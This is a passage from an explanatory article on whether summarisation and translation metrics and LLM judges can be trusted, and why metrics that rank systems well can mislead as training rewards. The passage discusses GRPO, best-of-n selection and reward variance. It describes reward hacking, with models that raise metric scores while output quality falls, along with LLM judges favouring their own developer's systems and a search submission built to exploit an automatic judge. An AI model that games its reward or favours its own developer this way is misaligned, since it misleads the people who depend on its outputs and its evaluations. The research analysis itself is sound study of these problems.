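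Metrics agree less with human ratings on single summaries from the same dataset. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found consistently weak correlations between automatic measures and the expert scores of the English summaries. *References Matter* (2025) used the expert ratings to calculate correlations for both single summaries and systems. The correlations were weak to absent for single summaries and generally higher for systems, though with few references the system correlations were still only weak to moderate for many of the rated qualities.

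An earlier study, *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), found almost no correlation between ROUGE and human scores. The study suggested that noise in the individual scores might explain this, and compared rankings of models instead. This raised the correlation to weak for all models together and to moderate for extractive models, which build a summary out of sentences from the article.

ROUGE does badly on single summaries partly because people summarise the same article very differently. *References Matter* scored each human-written summary in SummEval against the other human summaries of the same article. The highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for an article were about 35 points apart on average. The scores of all the systems' summaries for an article spanned less than 20 points, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the sets of references differed. So a summary's score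 can depend more on who wrote the reference than on which system wrote the summary. The choice of reference also affected system rankings. When each article had only one reference, as in most summarisation datasets, replacing it with another person's summary gave ROUGE and BLEU rankings that correlated only weakly to moderately with the original ones.

### Noisy raters and biased metrics

Wei and Jia call human ratings *unbiased*, because they assume the ratings are right on average, and metrics *biased*, because part of a metric's error remains no matter how large the test set is.

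For each pair of systems, Wei and Jia split the rate at which metric and raters disagreed on the resampled data into three parts:

$$\text{observed error} = c_0 \cdot \text{noise} + \text{bias} + c_1 \cdot \text{variance}$$

- *Bias* is 1 if the metric's usual choice is the worse system, and 0 otherwise.
- *Variance* is how often the metric departs from its usual choice on a resampled test set. The factor *c*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the usual choice is right and −1 if it is wrong, because a departure from a wrong choice is a correct answer.
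- *Noise* is how often a repeated human evaluation picks the worse system. The factor *c*<sub>0</sub> is twice the metric's probability of being right, minus 1. It is zero for a metric that is right half the time, since rater errors then create as many agreements as they destroy.

Suppose a metric picks the right system on only 10% of test sets, and human evaluations are wrong 5% of the time. Then *c*<sub>0</sub> is −0.8, and the observed error is −0.8 × 0.05 + 1 − 0.10 = 0.86. Rater noise makes the metric look slightly better here, because the raters sometimes make the same mistake.

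The table below gives averages over all pairs of systems, in per cent. The translation data cover 261 systems and 1,324 pairs from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019. The summarisation data cover 17 systems and 136 pairs from SummEval, in which three experts rated each summary. The human rows show how often one human evaluation disagrees with another of the same size.

| | Observed error | Noise term | Bias | Variance term |
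|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | | | | |
| Human evaluation | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| **Summarisation** | | | | |
| Human evaluation | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| ROUGE-4 | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| METEOR | 29.6 | 0.4 | 28.7 | 0.5 |
| BERTScore | 33.0 | −0.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |

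BERTScore is the best of these metrics for translation but does worse than ROUGE for summarisation. ROUGE's errors occurred under favourable conditions, with 11 references per article and the ROUGE-4 variant, which Wei and Jia included because it had done well in the original SummEval comparison. Lin's results came from the 2001 to 2003 competitions, which used different systems and articles, and they do not apply to SummEval.

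Results differ on other datasets. Oliva and colleagues list a 2013 study in which ROUGE-4 agreed best with human judgement of news summaries and ROUGE-1 worst, and a 2017 study in which ROUGE-1 did best. In a 2008 study of meeting summaries, ROUGE's correlation with human evaluation was low. A claim that ROUGE works at the system level therefore needs to specify the variant, the type of text and the systems.

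Human evaluation has limits too. In the 2020 WMT competition, the raters and most metrics disagreed about a pair of translation systems, and a second round of human evaluation agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia calculated that even a perfect annotator, who always gives an output its true score, would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a one-point difference on the 100-point scale with about 90% accuracy. This is because a system's outputs differ so much in quality that a small sample can be unrepresentative. The five best Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were less than three points apart.

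For close comparisons like these, a biased metric with steady scores may be the only practical tool. But the scores are steady because they are averaged over many outputs, so a reward that scores one output at a time lacks that steadiness.

### How the choice of systems changes the result

A single very bad system can make a metric look excellent. In this invented example, systems A to D are close in quality and E is far behind:

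| System | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 63 |
| Average metric score | 32 | 34 | 31 | 33 | 23 |

Among systems A to D, the correlation is 0, and the metric orders three of the six pairs correctly. Adding E raises the correlation to 0.94, although the metric still orders A to D no better than chance. Pairwise accuracy rises much less, from 50% to 70%.

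Mathur and colleagues raised this problem for translation metrics in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). Wei and Jia recount that Mathur's team found such outliers to be common in the test data and able to raise Pearson's correlation to almost any level. Mathur's team recommended pairwise accuracy instead, which is less sensitive to outliers and closer to how developers use metrics.

Even without an outlier, a metric does worse on pairs of systems that are close together. The near-zero correlation that Deutsch and colleagues reported for ROUGE in 2022 comes from such pairs. In SummEval, 20% of the pairs are less than half a ROUGE-1 point apart. On these pairs, τ was about 0.08, so ROUGE-1 ordered 54% of them correctly. The correlation rose as Deutsch and colleagues included pairs with wider gaps, which are easier to order.

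Agreement also depends on the quality of the summaries. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Peyrard, which found that standard metrics agreed with each other on summaries from older competitions but diverged strongly in the higher range where newer systems score. The metrics therefore cannot all agree with human raters in that range. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bhandari and colleagues, which similarly found that metrics agreed better with raters on articles that were easy to summarise, and worse as the summaries used more of their own wording.

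*References Matter* extended these tests to language models. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries that Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 wrote of 48 documents from 12 genres. The metrics correlated even less with these ratings than with those for the older systems in SummEval. Adding references, which had helped on SummEval, made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. The raters also tended to score the models' summaries above the human-written ones, so being closer to a reference did not necessarily make a summary better. For coherence, Claude's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the human-written ones 4.54.

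The number of systems can also produce impressive figures. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics in six Indian languages. For each language they took 150 articles to summarise and 150 sentences to translate. Three systems processed each input, and two native speakers rated the results. These are some of the results for summaries, where "focus" means that a summary contains only relevant information:

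| Metric | Correlation on single summaries (focus) | System-level τ |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| METEOR | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| LASER (compares numerical representations of sentences) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (a language model used as a judge) | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Most metrics reached a τ of 1.00, which Kulkarni and colleagues take as evidence that the metrics rank systems reliably. But three systems form only three pairs, so τ can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. A metric that ordered the systems at random would get a perfect score one time in six. The systems were also easy to tell apart, since GPT-4o mini wrote the best summaries in every language.

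ROUGE-2 has a higher correlation with human ratings on single summaries than BLEU, METEOR or LASER, but it is the only one of the four that ranks a pair of systems in the wrong order. With so few systems, this is weak evidence of how well it ranks them. The correlations on single outputs are much more informative because they are based on about 2,600 summaries and as many translations. The highest was 0.38, for DeepSeek-V3's scores of the fluency of translations.

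### Language models as judges

Developers now often ask a language model to assess an output or to choose the better of two, an approach known as *LLM-as-a-judge*. A common measure for such verdicts is Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. If both sides choose each option half the time, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70.

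*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with verdicts by human experts, the judges agreed with the experts in 79% to 85% of cases where the expert had a preference. But κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Ties probably account for part of this gap, because the percentages leave them out. Judges that did well on one kind of comparison also did not always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

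*JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 48 judge configurations rank systems, comparing them against a leaderboard based on human judgement. Han and Kim (2026) report in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* that this work showed a judge's quality on single verdicts can diverge from its quality at ranking systems. Others had taken such results to mean that a judge can be wrong on many single comparisons and still rank systems much as people do.

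Han and Kim tested this idea in a preregistered study, for which they fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. Five models judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering nine systems and 33 pairs of systems. One user had voted on each comparison. The models judged each one twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. Nine systems form 36 pairs in a ranking, so τ can be converted into a number of pairs in the wrong order:

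| Judge | κ with the users' votes | τ with the users' ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67. A ranking can thus be nearly correct despite low agreement on single comparisons, as for Flash-Lite and Haiku, but this is not always the case.

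The low κ values need some caution. They rest on single user votes, any of which may be careless or unusual, and the sample contained no tied votes, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. The votes also record what users liked, not which answer was correct. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have caused its poor result. Han and Kim report that they dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

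The difference between noise and bias is visible here too. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems for which users had a clear preference and drew random samples of the verdicts. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reproduced the users' preference in at least 95% of the samples for 22 of the pairs. For eight pairs, the users' own votes reached that level only with samples of 50 or more, so these two judges were less noisy than single users. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reach that level for 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts.

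Some of these failures probably reflect consistent preferences. Opus and Sonnet favoured systems from their own developer, Anthropic, more than users did. They ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while users ranked it seventh. More verdicts from the same judge would not correct such a preference. Using several judges may not help either, since the majority vote of all five reached a τ of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

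In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) studied language models that judge search results. They warn that comparing systems of widely varying quality inflates rank correlations for these judges too. In their own experiments, the judges had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences between search systems, and favoured systems that used language models.

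At TREC, a yearly evaluation campaign for search technology, automatic judgements had correlated well with human ones across the submitted systems. But Clarke and Dietz reported that a submission designed to exploit the automatic judge ranked fifth under that judge and 28th under human assessors.

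## What a learner needs from its reward

Böhm and colleagues argued in 2019 that ROUGE's weakness on single summaries makes it a poor reward, however well it ranks systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers validate ROUGE by comparing its averages for whole systems with average human ratings.
2. Reinforcement learning changes a model according to differences between the scores of single outputs for the same input.
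3. A metric can order the system averages correctly and still get those differences wrong.
4. A model trained on the metric may therefore raise its score without writing better summaries, or while writing worse ones.

Böhm and colleagues write that ROUGE's poor performance on single summaries "severely misleads" the learner, but the argument alone supports only the weaker claim that it may mislead.

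The claim about validation fits ROUGE and BLEU better than it fits newer metrics. Some of the newer ones were also tested on single outputs, though seldom for agreement within one model's outputs. The two-document example shows that a metric can be right about averages and wrong about every document. The claim about how training uses scores needs some mathematics.

### How scores change the policy

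Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid d)$ be the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to output *y* for input *d*, and let *R*(*d*, *y*) be the reward. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid d)}\big[R(d,y)\big]$$

The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises *J* fastest:

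$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid d)}\big[R(d,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid d)\big]$$

The factor ∇ log π is the direction that makes output *y* more likely. A training step samples some outputs, multiplies each one's direction by its reward, and adds up the results. If every reward is positive, each sample contributes a change in its own favour. But the probabilities have to sum to 1, so outputs for the same input can gain only at each other's expense. To see what follows from this, replace the reward with a quantity *b*(*d*) that is the same for every output for an input:

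$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(d)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid d)\big] = b(d) \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid d) = b(d)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for an input does not change the average training step. Engineers use this by subtracting a baseline from each reward, which makes the steps less erratic without changing their average direction. The reward minus the baseline is the output's *advantage*.

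PPO, a widely used training method, needs a second model to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematical problems, introduced a cheaper method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of *G* outputs for the same question, 64 in the paper's experiments, and calculates each output's advantage from the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the group:

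$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for the same prompt.

Suppose a summariser writes four summaries of an article, and ROUGE-1 gives them 30, 34, 36 and 40 points. The table shows the advantages for these scores and for two altered versions:

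| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 30, 34, 36, 40 | 35 | 3.6 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| 20 points added to each | 50, 54, 56, 60 | 55 | 3.6 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| First and last scores swapped | 40, 34, 36, 30 | 35 | 3.6 | 1.39, −0.28, 0.28, −1.39 |

Adding 20 points to every score could move the summariser far up a ranking of systems, but it would not change the training step. Swapping the first and last scores keeps the average at 35, so a system-level test would not detect the swap, but training would now make the first summary more likely instead of the last.

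In the statistical model of averaging, the system's quality *q<sub>i</sub>* drops out in the same way, because training draws samples from only one system at a time. This leaves the learner with the unrelated error *e<sub>ij</sub>*.

Differences between inputs drop out too, and they can make up most of what a metric measures. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The answers came from two Llama models, and each had a reference score. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The pooled correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. By Robinson's formula, with prompts as the groups, about 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement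 on prompt averages, which doesn't help choose between answers to one prompt.

### What agreement on single outputs is worth

To see how a reward affects human ratings, suppose that training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta x}$, where *x* is its metric score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The number η measures how far training has gone. At the start, the average human score for that input changes at the rate

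$$\frac{d\bar{z}}{d\eta} = \text{cov}(x, z) = r\, \sigma_x\, \sigma_z$$

Here *r* is the correlation between metric and human scores among the model's own outputs for the input, and σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> are the standard deviations of the two scores among those outputs. The formula is only approximate for a real network, which cannot adjust each output separately. But it shows that the metric must agree with raters about this model's outputs, or *r* will not be positive. The metric must also give those outputs different scores, and the outputs must differ in quality. The formula does not include the correlation between system averages.

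Many training objectives subtract a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The policy that maximises such an objective has exactly the form assumed here, with η = 1/λ.

The effect of stronger optimisation is easiest to calculate for *best-of-n selection*, in which one samples *n* outputs for an input and keeps the one with the highest metric score. If metric and human scores are jointly normal, an output's human score has one part that rises in a straight line with the metric score and another that is independent of it. Selecting by metric score does not change the average of the independent part. The expected gain in human score over a random choice is therefore

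$$\text{gain} = r\, \sigma_z\, E_n$$

where *E<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* independent standard normal values. It is 1.54 for *n* = 10 and 2.51 for *n* = 100. The table gives the gains in standard deviations:

| | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in metric score, for any *r* | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Gain in human score, *r* = 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 |
| Gain in human score, *r* = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
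| Gain in human score, *r* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in human score, *r* = −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.75 |

The metric score rises by the same amount whatever the value of *r*, so a developer cannot tell from a rising score which row applies. Extra samples also compensate poorly for a low *r*. Choosing from three samples with *r* = 0.9 gains 0.76 standard deviations, slightly more than choosing from 100 samples with *r* = 0.3. If *r* is negative, sampling more outputs makes the chosen one worse.

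If metric and human scores are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then under the best policy for the KL penalty, each standard deviation rise in the average metric score raises the average human score by *r* standard deviations. A weak positive correlation therefore slows improvement but never reverses it. The average human score can fall as the metric score rises only if the correlation is negative or the relation between the scores changes along the way.

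The formula also predicts that selection by a metric achieves a share *r* of the gain from perfect selection. Landesberg measured this share, which he calls *recovery*, for five language models that scored answers to about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
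| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, even though real scores are not exactly normally distributed. The pooled correlation would have overestimated recovery by 11 to 23 points.

These comparisons mix answers from different models and instructions. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg instead drew all the answers from a single model, as reinforcement learning does. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot is very small and used GPT-5.2's scores in place of human ones, so the exact figures mean little. Still, we would expect such a drop if samples from one model differ less than answers from several.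 Landesberg did not train any model and describes the application to reinforcement learning as an analogy.

### Is expected reward not a system-level score?

A defender of ROUGE can object that training uses differences between single outputs only as a means of raising *J*, the average metric score over inputs and outputs. A policy is a system, so *J* is that system's average score. Wei and Jia define a system's true quality in the same way, with human scores in place of metric scores. If a metric ranks systems correctly by their averages, a policy with a higher *J* should be a better policy. The metric's errors on single outputs should average out during training, as they do in an evaluation.

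The objection would hold if the metric ranked every possible policy correctly, but researchers validate metrics on a few existing systems. Lin's systems were older than ROUGE, so nobody had built them to maximise it. Training, by contrast, searches for the policy that scores highest on the metric.

The two-document example shows how much this matters. System D uses A's output for document 1, because it has the highest metric score there, and C's output for document 2 for the same reason. Raters gave those two outputs 2 and 4, and the metric gave them 6 and 8:

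| System | Average metric score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 3 |

D has the highest average metric score and the lowest average human score, so including it lowers the system-level correlation from 1 to −0.2. Every text D produces was already in the test on A, B and C, but D combines them in a new way.

One can build nine systems in total by choosing one of the three outputs for each document. Across all nine, the system-level correlation is −0.6. The perfect correlation for A, B and C came from the terms that compare metric scores on one document with human scores on another. If the choice for one document is independent of the choice for the other, those terms vanish. For *M* documents, the covariance across all such combinations is

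$$\text{cov}(\bar{x}, \bar{z}) = \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{cov}_i(x_{ij}, z_{ij})$$

Only comparisons of the same texts remain, so on this larger set of systems a metric can rank averages well only if it also ranks outputs for the same input well. A neural network's outputs for different documents cannot be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. But the training step moves the network towards such a combination of outputs as far as those parameters allow.

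For a related reason, the metric's errors can't be relied on to average out in training. In an evaluation, the systems write their outputs before the metric is applied, so overestimates and underestimates can offset each other. Training makes an output more likely because its score is high, and the score may be high because the metric overestimates the output's quality. For example, the metric scores each of D's two outputs four points higher than the raters do.

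*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and the true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves a result for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning roughly that its policies can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the highest possible reward are considered, because they also form a set with an open region.

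Part of the reason is that, in text generation, every error a metric makes on a pair of outputs creates an error on a pair of systems. If the metric and raters disagree about two outputs for the same input, shifting a little of a policy's probability from the output that raters like to the one with the higher metric score produces a new policy with a higher average metric score but a lower average human score than the original.

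A metric that orders every pair of outputs correctly can still mislead as a training reward. Suppose three summaries of an article get human scores of 0, 3 and 10, and metric scores of 0, 6 and 10. A model that always writes the middle summary averages 6 on the metric and 3 with raters. A model that writes the worst and the best equally often averages 5 on both. The first model scores higher than the second on the metric but lower with raters, because the metric overstates how good the middle summary is.

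Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some proxies differ from the true reward but never reverse its ordering of those policies. So a metric can rank all the systems in a competition without reversing the true order of any two, and still be hackable once training can reach other policies.

This standard is demanding because a single pair of policies ranked in opposite orders makes a proxy hackable, even if training never reaches either of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to bad results in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as clearly too restrictive. The objection from expected reward therefore keeps some practical force, since the worst policies may stay out of reach if training stops early or a penalty holds the policy near its starting point.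 The drawback of staying close is that successive versions of a model in training differ very little from each other, and ROUGE is least reliable in such close comparisons.

### Why the scores must also differ enough

The rate formula contains σ<sub>x</sub> as well as *r*, so a reward can order all of a model's outputs correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examined this problem for reward models. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward over the outputs that the policy samples for a prompt. It equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two random samples:

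$$\text{Var}_{y}[R(d,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(R(d,y) - R(d,y'))^2\big]$$

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two outputs gets the higher reward, while reward variance depends on the size of the gap. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so Razin and colleagues put rewards on a common scale before comparing them. A learner needs a reward that widely separates the outputs the model is likely to write. A reward that mainly separates fluent text from gibberish may give those outputs nearly the same score.

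The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training. If *V* is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward. When the variance is low, the gradient is nearly zero and changes slowly, so it cannot grow quickly.

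A second theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each output. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that makes training raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes training raise it quickly. The accurate reward ranks all outputs correctly, but training is slow because the outputs the policy is likely to produce get nearly the same reward. Training is fast with the inaccurate one because it scores a single good output far above the rest, even though it may order the rest wrongly.

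Böhm and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2019. In their view, an evaluation metric should rank summaries of every quality level, type and genre, while a reward mainly has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones, and can be specific to one task.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, with different shares of prompts for which the compared outputs came from Pythia itself. The remaining comparisons used existing outputs from a dataset called UltraFeedback. They also made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows some of these rewards:

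| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on Pythia's outputs | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both sets of outputs) had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only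 a handful of rewards, including one deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

In the two accuracy columns, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback outputs did well on that dataset but poorly on Pythia's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern worked poorly as training rewards and tended to cause reward hacking. Both columns measure agreement on single outputs, which is the right level for validating a reward, but such a test can still mislead if the outputs come from models other than the one being trained.

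A large variance is not enough either. In another experiment with several language models and four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and this increase did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained.

Best-of-n selection needs only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them don't slow it down as they slow training. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it, however small the gaps. But exact ties affect selection. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of same-prompt answer pairs were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Ties fell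 from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. However, the pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised the recovery figures. Direct comparison also did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget.

In GRPO, a group of outputs with identical scores provides no training signal, because each score's difference from the group mean is zero. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes this problem for hard reasoning tasks, where most attempts are wrong and get a reward of 0. BLEU without smoothing causes the same problem on short texts, where it often gives a score of 0.

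Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes small differences count, even when they are meaningless. Scores of 35.00, 35.04, 35.06 and 35.10 give the same advantages as 30, 34, 36 and 40. If the first four scores differ only because of accidental word choices, the model still takes a full-sized training step towards the summary that scored 35.10.

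## Why a weak reward can lower quality and not only slow learning

A reward that correlates weakly but positively with human scores slows improvement but does not reverse it by itself. Yet Gehrmann recounts that models trained on overlap metrics learned to write non-fluent text that scored high on those metrics.

To see what else is needed for such a decline, put both scores on the same scale and write the metric score as the human score plus an error, *x* = *z* + *e*. Then

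$$\text{cov}(x,z) = \text{var}(z) + \text{cov}(z,e)$$

Quality starts to fall when this covariance is negative, which happens only if the metric overrates bad outputs so much that the second term outweighs the first. Random noise does not cause this. The more dangerous errors come from selection, from aspects of quality the metric leaves out, and from kinds of output on which nobody has checked the metric.

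### Random noise

Suppose two summaries differ in quality by one point, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of three points. Comparing their scores once ranks them correctly 59% of the time. If the errors are drawn independently each time, averaging 100 comparisons ranks them correctly 99% of the time. Similarly, reinforcement learning makes thousands of small updates, and errors without a consistent direction cancel across them. This noise makes training slower and less steady, but it does not change the average direction of the updates.

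ROUGE always gives the same text the same score against the same reference, so scoring a summary again repeats any error. Errors caused by chance wording can still average out across documents if they are unrelated from one document to the next, because the same parameters produce every summary. They may not average out if the model trains on the same documents so often that it learns which words happen to score well for each one.

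*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the effect of noise in a reward model's training data. Much smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons of answers supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. In one version, noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but the small models still selected better answers as the data grew, and the gains followed nearly the same type of curve as without noise.

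### Errors that selection picks out

Choosing outputs by their scores favours those that the metric overrates, even if its errors are independent of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with score *c* when quality and error are independent and normal:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x=c] = \mathbb{E}[z] + \big(c-\mathbb{E}[z]-\mathbb{E}[e]\big)\,\frac{\text{var}(z)}{\text{var}(z)+\text{var}(e)}$$

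If the error has three times the variance of quality, an output that scores four points above average is on average only one point better, and the other three points are error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy. In practice, this means discounting high scores. But if all scores are equally unreliable, the correction doesn't change the order of the outputs.

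Under these assumptions the gain is disappointing but never negative. The result changes if the metric is more reliable for some outputs than for others, as an example by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, shows. Quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The metric is exact for outputs more than one point from the mean. For all others it adds a normal error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The error thus averages zero at every level of quality, and the correlation between metric and quality is 0.52. The table shows what happens if one keeps only outputs above a given score:

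| Lowest score kept | Share of outputs kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

Stricter selection raises quality at first and then lowers it, because most very high scores belong to ordinary outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. At still higher thresholds, average quality slowly recovers towards 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but the calculation leads to 1. If the error were independent of quality, average quality would grow without limit.

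### An aspect of quality that the metric leaves out

Suppose that the human score of a summary is the sum of its content and its fluency, while the metric measures only content. Three existing systems and two later versions of the third might look like this:

| | Content (metric score) | Fluency | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| System B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| System C | 6 | 6 | 12 |
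| System C after some training | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| System C after more training | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Content and fluency rise and fall together across systems A, B and C, so the metric correlates perfectly with human scores even though it ignores fluency, which is half of quality. Training then breaks this link by packing more content into the summary, which lowers fluency by two points for each point of content gained. With each of these gains, the metric score rises by one and the human score falls by one.

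Quality falls only because the model loses more fluency than it gains in content. If it lost half a point of fluency for each point of content, quality would still rise. The loss per point can also grow during training, for example if the model first drops filler words and later drops words needed for correct grammar. If adding *c* points of content lowers fluency by *c*²/4 points, quality changes by *c* − *c*²/4. It peaks one point above its starting value at *c* = 2, returns to that value at *c* = 4 and then keeps falling.

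Skalse and colleagues summarise a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that maximising a proxy reward can push the true reward arbitrarily low if the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. The proof assumes that each feature brings diminishing benefits and becomes harder to increase as it grows.

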